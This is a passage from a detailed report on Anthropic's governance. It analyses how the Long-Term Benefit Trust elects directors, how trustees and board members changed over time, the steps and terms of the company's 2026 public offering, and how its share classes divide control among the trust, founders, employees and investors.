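The table counts Liddell as the trust's choice, but Anthropic did not say who had elected him. loops inferred that the trust had, because the Amodeis appeared to hold the two seats that belong to common stockholders. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first reached the same conclusion but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee. If so, the trust's majority included the company's president, one of the executives the board supervises.

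Anthropic's wording fits Liddell better. If Daniela Amodei had counted as one of the trust's directors in 2025, she, Kreps and Hastings would already have held three of the five seats, and the company could have announced a majority eleven months earlier. But the certificate then gave common stockholders only one seat, and both Amodeis were on the board. A director normally stays in office until a successor is elected, so one of them may have remained in a seat that the trust was entitled to fill.

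By loops's count, Anthropic announced none of its four largest private rounds while trust-elected directors were a majority. It announced the $30 billion Series G the day before Liddell joined the board and the $65 billion Series H six days after Kreps left. The board may well have agreed the terms of the Series H while Kreps was still serving, and nothing suggests that he or the others opposed it. But for most of the time that investors saw the trust do no harm to their interests, the other directors could outvote the trust's.

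### The empty seat and the chief executive's extra vote

Kreps stepped down after two years, which loops presumed was because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. In its S-1 that month, Anthropic described the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which counts an empty seat towards the majority even though nobody votes from it.

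On a full board, the trust's four directors can win any ordinary vote four to three. With six directors, the same disagreement produces a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive can normally break.

If the founders and Razavi want to release a model and the trust's three directors object, the vote is tied. A tied motion usually fails, but the chief executive's extra vote lets the release go ahead. If the trust's directors instead propose a delay, their three votes are not enough to pass it. To pass or block a motion, they need the support of a director the trust did not elect.

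Dario Amodei could not use his extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest. A tied motion would still fail, and he would keep his job. If the conflict also kept him from casting his ordinary vote, the trust's directors could win three to two.

The trustees could end this situation at any time by electing a fourth director, so the vacancy is less serious than a legal limit on their power, at least if they see a disputed vote coming. The certificate requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. With a few days' warning, the trustees could elect a candidate they had already chosen, but they would hardly have time to find one. After Kreps left, more than four months passed without a successor.

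### Changes among the trustees

The trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Jason Matheny left in December 2023, three months after Anthropic introduced the first five trustees. He ran the RAND Corporation and wanted to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust replaced neither until June 2025, so three trustees were responsible for electing directors during the longest gap in appointments to the board. The shortage of trustees may explain part of that gap.

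| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | global health | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | international development | 2023 | by July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | effective altruism charities | 2023 | by July 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | national security | June 2025 | |
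| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | economics | mid-2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | physics | October 2026 | |

Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on July 9, although Lichtenberg says he joined in June. By late October the trust had four members and one vacancy, and Shah was the only one of the original five still serving.

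Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had been a trustee for about seven months. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock, but the move shows that they can still have a financial reason to stay on good terms with management, because they may hope for an executive job, which normally comes with a salary and shares. Nothing public suggests that this affected Cuéllar's conduct.

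Stubbs had a weaker connection. He had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped it get access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role less than three weeks before joining the trust.

### Too little AI safety expertise?

Critics have objected to whom the trust has chosen as well as how long it took. Kingston quoted an earlier comment by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had called it "maybe quite concerning" if the two AI safety experts, Matheny and Christiano, had not been replaced by similar people while the trust was also electing directors from outside the field. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston judged that the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but the danger of losing control of an AI system less well. However,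 he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The S-1 lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in it.

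Anthropic has given a reason for each choice. It pointed to Fontaine's years at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Defense Policy Board, at a time when advanced AI increasingly affects relations between states. It said Cuéllar's knowledge of law and government would help as public institutions adopted AI. Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke, who had led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, to improve the company's understanding of how AI affects workers and economies. She praised Stubbs, who shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, for following evidence that contradicted the prevailing view in his field.

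The more general case for such people is that a trustee's job is to choose directors, judge their work and replace them if they fall short, not to test models. Someone who has run a large institution may do this better than a specialist in machine learning, and the trustees can consult outside experts on technical questions. A former central banker also knows what it is like to make unpopular decisions under pressure from powerful people.

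This argument is weaker because the directors, like the trustees, mostly lack technical knowledge. The trust elected executives from software, entertainment and medicine, and probably one from corporate finance. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is useful experience for deciding when a product is safe enough to sell. He and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But the only AI researcher on the board was Dario Amodei. If he and his staff told the committee that a model was safe, its members would need outside help to judge whether the tests were any good.

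### Has the trust changed a decision?

The trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision at Anthropic, including on financing. It has elected directors and advised the company's leaders, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. Bilanz described the trust as able to block important decisions, but it can do so only through the directors it elects. There are no public reports of those directors voting down a proposal or of the trust removing one of them.

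Several of Anthropic's decisions might have involved the trust. In 2025 Anthropic decided to seek money from the Gulf, which set its need for capital against the public interest. The trust exists for questions of this kind, but the trustees' view of the plan never became public. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, according to 杨 in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*. Withdrawing a product is costly, but the pressure came from the government, and the trust has no known role in the withdrawal.

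The board's growth is weak evidence of the trustees' influence. When common stockholders gained a seat, the trust gained one too, so it kept a majority, four seats to three. The trustees may have insisted on this, or the founders may have offered it, since the company would have broken its public promise if the trust had lacked a majority.

The silence may mean that the trust has had no reason to intervene. Anthropic's founders designed the trust, its trustees consult them before making appointments, and its directors took their seats knowing the company's mission. If the board and the executives usually agree, the board rarely needs to overrule them. Executives may also drop plans before proposing them because they expect the directors to object, which would leave no record.

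A trust too weak to intervene would look the same from outside. Its directors were a minority of the board for nearly the whole period, and the trustees may not have known enough to recognize a bad decision. The fear of stockholders that Stein-Perlman described in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* may also have held them back.

Because board discussions are private, the two are hard to tell apart. If trustees asked for two more weeks of testing before a release, the public would see a new model whether or not the company agreed. The model would come out two weeks sooner if the company refused, but the public would have no way of knowing that anyone had asked for a delay.

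The departures so far have ordinary explanations: Matheny and Christiano had other work, Kreps probably had a conflict of interest, and Cuéllar went to work for Anthropic. These departures are harder to interpret than a resignation in protest or the removal of a director after a disputed vote would be.

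## June to December 2026: the steps towards a public offering

Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20, 2026, and its Class A stock now trades on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. The process had begun less than six months earlier, when the company sent regulators a confidential draft. Anthropic announced very little until late October, and most of what the public knew about its plans came from news reports based on unnamed sources or leaked documents.

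| Date in 2026 | Step | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 | company announcement |
| August 18 | Plan for extra founder votes emerges | press report |
| September 17 | Anthropic splits its Class A and Class N stock | company disclosure in October |
| September 24 | Request for stockholders' approval of the founders' votes emerges | press report |
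| September 28 | Contents of the draft prospectus emerge | press report |
| October 18 | Anthropic proposes the Public Benefit Fund | company announcement |
| October 22 | Meetings with potential investors emerge | press report |
| October 26 | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly | filing |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds third-quarter results | filing |
| November 18 | The S-1 takes effect and Anthropic sets the price | company announcement |
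| November 19 | Trading begins | company announcement |
| November 20 | Buyers pay for their shares | company announcement |

### The confidential draft

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by filing an S-1, which describes its business, accounts, risks and stock. It can submit a draft privately first. The SEC's staff comment on the draft, and the company can revise it or abandon the plan before competitors see its accounts.

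Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, four days after the Series H, that it had submitted such a draft. The announcement was only a few sentences long because companies may not offer shares to the public before they file publicly. An SEC rule lets them announce a planned offering if they give only basic facts. Anthropic gave no price or number of shares and said only that it would have "the option to go public" after the SEC's review. The submission did not commit Anthropic to anything or set a timetable, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) pointed out.

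Anthropic had reasons to go public quickly. SpaceX had filed to go public in late May and OpenAI was reportedly planning a listing too, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Some analysts argued that there might not be enough investor demand for two large AI offerings at once.

### Reports about the founders' votes

The Information, a technology news site, was the first to report a change in control, on August 18. It said that Anthropic was preparing stock with extra votes for Dario Amodei and the other co-founders, and that the trust would continue to elect most of the board. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed the report and warned that the details were unknown and the plans could still change.

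On September 17, Anthropic split its Class A and Class N stock ten for one, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). Each share became ten, each worth a tenth as much, so nobody's percentage of the company changed. A split makes single shares affordable to small investors. Without it, the $83 offering price would have been $830. The split also multiplied the number of shares Anthropic was allowed to issue, which required amending the certificate of incorporation. In the certificate as amended that month, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust.

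If Anthropic split or combined its Class T shares, the trust's power would not change, because the trust holds them all.

A week later, The Information reported that Anthropic was asking stockholders to give the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Reuters summarised the report in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published by Business Standard. Reuters had also reported that the offering might be delayed until after the US midterm elections in November. The founders each owned only about 2% of the company, and the vote was due "in the coming days", according to Dina's *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (2026).

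Creating the founders' new class of stock required another amendment to the certificate, which under Delaware law needed approval from the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock. Anthropic's private investors therefore had a say in whether the founders would outvote them, although Amazon and Google had no ordinary vote. Anthropic later completed its offering with the new class in place, which implies that stockholders approved it. They had a strong reason to, since the listing would give them a public market for their own shares.

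Reuters obtained the draft prospectus, the part of the S-1 that investors receive, and described it on September 28. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a later version of the Reuters story, confirmed the 50.1% figure and named the company through which the founders would vote. The draft also contained the first detailed financial accounts. Revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The draft's main terms did not change before the public filing.

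Bilanz reported that by October 22 Anthropic was meeting potential investors. Before a company publicly files its S-1, SEC rules permit such meetings only with large institutions and similar professional investors, who can indicate whether they would buy and at roughly what price.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, eight days before it filed publicly, Anthropic proposed setting aside some of its stock for the public good. Under the plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's later announcements about the offering do not mention the fund or the stockholders' decision on it.

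Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at the Series H valuation and about $75 billion at the public offering price. The additional steps, which the board may decide not to take, could make the fund grow much faster than the company. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would begin with $50 billion of stock. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the fund's stake to 7%, or $105 billion, so the fund would more than double while the company grew by half.

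Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example was workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and thought bolder measures might be necessary. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) listed nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact as the intended recipients. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving in any country.

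The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. American charities receive tax advantages but must keep to charitable purposes, and Anthropic preferred a form that would let it switch between kinds of giving. This flexibility also makes the commitment weaker than a gift to an independent foundation, because the owner of a limited liability company can normally change its rules or close it.

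Because Anthropic owns the fund, its board would ultimately control it, and the trustees would have indirect influence through the directors they elect. Anthropic had not disclosed who would run the fund from day to day or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund is unlikely to affect stockholder votes while it holds the shares, since Delaware law generally bars a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary. Anthropic's ownership also means that other stockholders would bear the cost only as the fund sold its shares or gave them away.

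Anthropic said that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. At about 2% of the company each, their pledges would account for about 11 of those 20 percentage points. Each founder can decide where their donations go, whereas the fund's 5% would belong to the company.

### What the public filing did

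Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26. Anthropic (2026) said it intended to list on Nasdaq but had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. Primack (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the filing suggested trading could start before Thanksgiving, ahead of any listing by OpenAI.

Once a company has filed, it may offer shares to the public through a preliminary prospectus, but it may not sell any or accept an offer to buy until the registration takes effect. By default, that happens 20 days after filing. Like most companies, Anthropic included a clause on the S-1's cover that delayed this until the SEC agreed. Until then, it could have changed the terms or withdrawn the offering.

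Before the SEC consents to an offering, its staff check whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or the voting rights are fair. Buyers can sue over material errors or omissions in an effective S-1 without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's description of the trust in the S-1 therefore carries more legal risk for the company than its earlier blog posts did.

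Two SEC rules largely fixed the rest of the timetable, as the forecasting firm FutureSearch explained in *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*. After a confidential review, a company must wait 15 days from its public filing before it begins a roadshow, the presentations that market its shares to investors, so Anthropic could not start until November 10. But its latest accounts, to June 30, would become too old on November 12. Two days were too few to market such a large offering, so Anthropic had to add third-quarter accounts first. FutureSearch concluded that November 18 or 19 was the earliest realistic date for setting the share price.

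Some critics accused Anthropic of leaving the third quarter out of the first S-1 to hide poor results. Mowshowitz rejected this, arguing that the company could not have prepared full accounts to the required standard within 26 days of the quarter's end, and correctly expected them in the next amendment. In that amendment, filed on November 2, Anthropic disclosed the third-quarter operating loss, which followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo traced the change to $5 billion of spending on short-term computing. Investors had this information for 16 days before committing their money.

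### The price and the sale

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed the sale of 825 million shares, including some that belonged to existing stockholders, for between $70 and $78 each. The next day the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering would include more shares, at $83 each.

| | Plan on November 17 | Terms on November 18 | Sale on November 20 |
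|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total before fees | $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

The last increase came from the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares. Anthropic had given them an option to buy 15% more stock at the offering price, and they used all of it. The widely reported total of $81.3 billion leaves out these extra shares but still beat the previous record, the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News.

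Until November 18, any valuation for the offering was an expectation. That day, ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported a target of $1.4 trillion, about what the top of the price range implied. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Public buyers acquired about 6% of the company, about the same share as Anthropic had sold in each of its four largest private rounds.

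Almost all the money from the offering went to Anthropic, which received $91.6 billion before fees. Existing stockholders sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion. Anthropic raised a further $26.0 billion that day, 22% of its total, by selling non-voting Class N stock to seven suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They also paid $83 a share. Because Anthropic sold this stock privately to a few companies, it did not have to register the sale. Amazon, which had the most valuable stake of the earlier supplier-investors, did not take part.

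The founders' special share was due to be created immediately before the closing on November 20. Investors who traded on November 19 did so before the founders had their majority of the general vote, although the prospectus had disclosed that they would get it.

Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing to sell their shares, but Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of theirs on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

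The stock opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price of $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the stock rose on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows. Anthropic would have raised about $15.6 billion more if it had sold its shares in the offering at the closing price, so demand at $83 was stronger than the company needed.

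The price fell back over the following week. In *SEC Form 4*, a disclosure that company insiders must file when they trade, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao (2026), reported selling 830,000 shares on November 27 at average prices of about $90 and $92. Those prices were still 8% to 11% above the offering price.

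## Who would control Anthropic under the October 2026 filing

Anthropic's S-1 of October 26 set out a new division of power among its stockholders, which took effect when the offering closed on November 20. The trust can elect four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board together.

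It is harder to establish who can change the trust itself. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Until the listing, private investors had a large part in any such decision.

### The five classes of common stock

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes | When it converts or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and other stockholders | full | one per share | does not convert and has no end date |
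| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | same as Class A | none, except where the law requires them | becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | none | 50.1% of the general vote | ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
| T | the trust (one share) | none | elects and removes a majority of the directors | no end date |
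| E | employees other than the co-founders | none | certain limited matters | the holder loses it on joining a rival |

The public can buy only Class A. Class N also includes 846.8 million shares that, according to Lichtenberg, Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund. When a holder sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the buyer receives Class A stock and can vote, so the number of Class A votes will grow if Amazon and Google sell their shares.

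Anthropic states in the S-1 that the trust's single share of Class T stock "does not otherwise have voting rights" on matters that go to stockholders generally. The trust's four seats and the founders' 50.1% are therefore separate powers and cannot meaningfully be added together as shares of one vote.

### How Class F keeps its majority

Founder LLC belongs to the seven co-founders, whom Popular AI lists as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The number of votes attached to its Class F share rises and falls with the number of Class A votes, so that Class F always has 50.1% of the total.

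Class F always has 50.1% of the combined Class A and Class F votes, slightly more than all the Class A shares together. This works out to about 1.004 Class F votes for every Class A vote, so if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the number of Class F votes doubles too.

The founders also own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each according to Lichtenberg, or roughly 1.68 billion in all. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical round totals of Anthropic's Class A shares.

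| | 10 billion Class A shares | 20 billion Class A shares |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of Class F | 10.04 billion | 20.08 billion |
| Class F's share of the vote | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Share of the vote from the founders' own Class A stock | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| **Founders' total** | **58.5%** | **54.3%** |
| Founders' total after giving away 80% of their Class A stock | 51.8% | 50.9% |

New stock can dilute the founders' Class A shares, but it can't reduce their total voting power below 50.1%. Their share of the votes cast will usually be higher, because many small investors never vote. If holders of only 7 billion of the 10 billion Class A shares voted, Class F alone would cast 59% of the votes.

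The usual way to keep founders in control is to give them shares with extra votes, often ten per share. Suppose a founder holds 100 such shares, with 1,000 votes, and the public holds 900 ordinary shares. The founder has a narrow majority, but loses it if the company sells another 200 ordinary shares, or if the founder gives away 20 high-vote shares that become ordinary shares when transferred. The founder therefore has a reason to avoid raising money through share sales and to keep their own shares.

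Class F removes both reasons. That suits Anthropic, which expects to keep selling stock and whose founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg wrote that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F vote.

At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares, 1.3% of the company, were worth about $20 billion. Earlier reports put the figure at about 2%, perhaps because they counted options and convertible notes differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described Dario Amodei's stake as one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive. After the pledged gifts, the seven founders would together own less than 2% of Anthropic but still have a majority of the general vote.

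The founders may also keep voting some donated shares. Rijo reported that Anthropic filed two irrevocable proxies, agreements that permanently let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. If other charities signed similar agreements when they received founders' stock, the gifts would not reduce the founders' votes.

Once the founders have made their gifts, other stockholders will rely on people whose financial interest in the company is small compared with their power over it. The same is true of the trustees, who have no financial interest at all. But each founder would still keep about $4 billion of stock at the offering price, a strong personal reason to care about its value. A founder who wants to give more to charity also gains from a higher share price.

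Founder control has become common among newly listed companies. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, cited by Lichtenberg. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because the founders' majority does not depend on how much stock they own and a separate body elects most of the board.

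### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | the trust |
| Electing the other three directors | the founders, through Class F |
| Appointing or dismissing the chief executive, approving large commitments | the board, by majority vote |
| Selling the whole company or amending its certificate | the board, and then the founders through Class F |
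| Developing, pricing and moderating Claude | executives and staff, under the board's supervision |

On a full board, the trust's four directors can pass or block any ordinary motion. They could dismiss the chief executive, refuse a contract or delay a model, and the founders could not reverse the decision in a stockholder vote. According to Popular AI, the S-1 gives the trustees themselves no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can only advise the company and choose its directors.

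A merger or an amendment to the certificate needs approval from both the board and the stockholders. The trust's directors can block either one by refusing to approve it, and the founders can block either one by voting against it, so Anthropic cannot be sold unless both groups agree. If they did agree, the Class A holders outside the founders' group could not block the sale, even if they all voted no.

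The filing is less clear about the decision for which the trust matters most, which is whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus does not make it immediately obvious who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit instruction to defer to the board. Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's business by default, so the directors could stop a release. But executives can release a model without a board vote unless the directors have told them otherwise, and customers may already be using it by the time the board meets.

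The listing also strengthened the founders' position among the directors. Until then, the preferred investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, held the deciding vote between the trust's three directors and the two Amodeis. The founders can now elect someone else to her seat. If they filled all three of their seats with people who agreed with them, a vacancy among the trust's directors would leave the board tied three to three. The chief executive could break that tie if the listed company kept the rule that loops found in the September certificate.

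The trustees give up more by leaving a seat empty than they did before the listing. When the board is full, the founders can win a disputed vote only by persuading one of the trust's directors.

### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors must also oversee executives' pay and choose or recommend board candidates. These rules are meant to protect scattered stockholders from managers who might otherwise set their own pay and choose the directors who supervise them.

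A "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half of the voting power for electing directors, may opt out of all of these rules but must still have an independent audit committee. The exemption is based on the assumption that a controlling owner, whose own money is also at risk, can look after the stockholders' interests without help.

A Reuters report carried by KSL attributes Anthropic's status to the trust's power over the board. The trust is an odd fit for the exemption because it has no money at risk. If its trustees neglected their work, they would have no financial loss to alert them that executives were overpaid.

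Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. She also chairs the board and belongs to Founder LLC, so she can help both propose and elect candidates for the founders' three seats. The trust still chooses its four directors, though the committee could influence the work the board gives them.

The exemption has had less effect on the makeup of the board as a whole. Of the six directors in office in October 2026, only the Amodeis worked for the company, and Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected, was the lead independent director. Anthropic would probably have met the requirement for a majority of independent directors without the exemption.

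### If the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders vote the Class F share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, the S-1 splits the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 6 billion of 10 billion Class A votes favor a proposal, about 6.02 billion of the 10.04 billion Class F votes would too. The proposal would pass with 60% of the total, the same percentage as without Class F.

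Class A holders would therefore decide the matter. If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side must have at least four votes, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a choice among three or more candidates. A deadlock becomes more likely when an even number of founders remain. This exception may be why the S-1 says only that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

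As founders leave, each remaining member gains influence. Four of the seven can direct the vote today. If only three remained, two could direct 50.1% of the votes at what might be the most valuable company in the world. The only minimum in the filing is the rule that ends Class F once fewer than three founders have been in the LLC for 90 days.

After Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would be the strongest single body, because it would choose four directors to the stockholders' three and the founders could no longer outvote the public. But it would still lack general votes, so the new stockholder majority could reject a merger that the trust's directors had approved, which public investors cannot do while the founders remain.

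The S-1 also limits how quickly that majority could change the board. Once Class F has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will stand for election each year. If each group contained one of the three directors elected by Class A holders, someone who bought a majority of the Class A stock would need three annual meetings to replace all three, and would then control three of the seven seats.

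Many American companies once staggered their directors' terms to discourage hostile takeovers, but this century most large ones have moved to electing all directors every year. By default, Delaware law also allows stockholders to remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Staggered terms add little protection against a takeover while the trust elects a majority of the directors, but they would matter much more if the trust had lost its stock. With two or three of seven directors standing each year, a buyer would need two annual meetings to win a majority.

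### How the trust could be overruled

The founders' 50.1% alone is not enough to amend the certificate and abolish the trust's rights. The board would first have to approve the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust would also be entitled to a separate class vote.

Founders and employees who wanted to overrule the trust would therefore need a power that already existed in the company's documents. That power could come from the terms of the Class T stock, whose voting rights might depend on a vote by other people, or from the trust agreement, which might let the founders and employees change the trust's rules or replace its trustees. Before the listing, loops thought the trust agreement was the more likely source. Anthropic filed both documents, along with a founder agreement, as exhibits to the S-1.

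Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees must act together. The employees' role almost certainly comes from their Class E stock. According to the S-1's cover, Class E shares carry a vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". If those protections cover the trust's powers, the founders need the employees' approval to change those powers.

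The size of the vote each group needs is unconfirmed, as is whether the board or the Class A holders must also agree. Stokel-Walker reported that changes to the structure require substantial agreement from several parties, which fits a rule requiring more than one consent, but did not specify the parties.

The missing percentages matter a great deal. In a hypothetical company with seven founders and 5,000 employees, each with one vote, four founders and 2,501 employees could make a change that required a simple majority of both groups. If the change required three quarters of both, six founders and 3,750 employees would have to agree. Under the higher requirement, the trust could survive a serious dispute between its trustees and management as long as 1,251 employees sided with the trustees.

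#### The employees' part

Several features of Class E make it hard for anyone else to cast the employees' votes. The co-founders cannot hold the stock, so they cannot approve a change once as founders and again as staff. Buying Class A shares would not give a hostile buyer any Class E stock. Rijo reported that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, which prevents a rival from gaining influence over the trust by hiring Anthropic's staff. Employees who retired or left for a university would not lose the stock under that rule alone.

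Employees may be well placed to judge a dispute about safety. They know more about the company's models than public investors do, and many joined because of its mission. The founders would also have to persuade thousands of people, which would be hard to do in secret.

But employees are not independent of the executives whom the trust's directors supervise, because those executives decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Although Class E has no economic rights, the employees who vote it usually own other stock that would lose value if the directors withheld a profitable model.

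OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023, but their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive within four days. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's founders could ask employees to vote as well as sign a similar threat. A successful vote could remove the trust's power and the directors it had elected. The vote might take longer than four days, depending on whether the rules require a meeting and a notice period.

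An override of this kind lets founders and staff stop trustees who become careless or want to release a model that the company's own researchers consider dangerous. It gives the trust much less protection if the founders and staff are making the mistake, for example by persuading themselves that a model is safe because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

#### What investors lost

The final version of the earlier supermajority provision required either 85% of all general votes or separate approval from the founders and two groups of preferred investors. It gave employees no separate vote. If Mowshowitz's reading is complete, the new rule reverses this by giving employees a vote on the trust and investors none.

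Anthropic could not have kept the old group count unchanged, because the listed company has no preferred stock, but it could have kept the 85% requirement. With 10 billion Class A shares, the founders would have 58.5% of the general vote and would need about 64% of the remaining Class A votes to reach 85%. Public stockholders could then have voted to block changes to the trust or to approve them. Under the new structure, Class A holders have no confirmed role of this kind.

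In 2023, Morley and colleagues defended the supermajority provision partly as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. That argument is weaker when founders and employees hold the power. If the trust's directors sacrificed profits against outside investors' wishes, those investors would have to hope that the founders and employees objected too. The new rule still allows Anthropic to correct a trust that is working badly, which was the old provision's other purpose.

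The change also prevents large funds and suppliers from combining their shares to remove the trust, however many they buy. These investors were among those the trust's critics worried about in 2024. Any attempt to remove the trust would now have to come from inside the company and be led by the founders, who also designed the trust.

#### If the trust lost its stock

The founders could gain a great deal if Class T ended. Under Delaware's default rules, stockholders would then elect every director in the general vote unless the certificate provided otherwise.

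| | While Class F exists | After Class F ends |
|---|---|---|
| **While Class T exists** | trust elects four directors, founders elect three | trust elects four, Class A holders elect three |
| **After Class T ends** | founders elect all seven | Class A holders elect all seven |

The bottom row assumes those default rules. If they apply, the employees' vote is an important check on the founders, who could otherwise remove the trust and take its four seats. Founders and employees might also replace the trustees and leave Class T in place, and the new trustees would then elect the four directors.

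It is unconfirmed who would replace the founders in an override after Class F ends. If the founders' consent were still required and too few of them remained to give it, the trust could become almost impossible to change without its own agreement. If employees could instead act alone or with Class A holders, the trust would depend on people the company hires.

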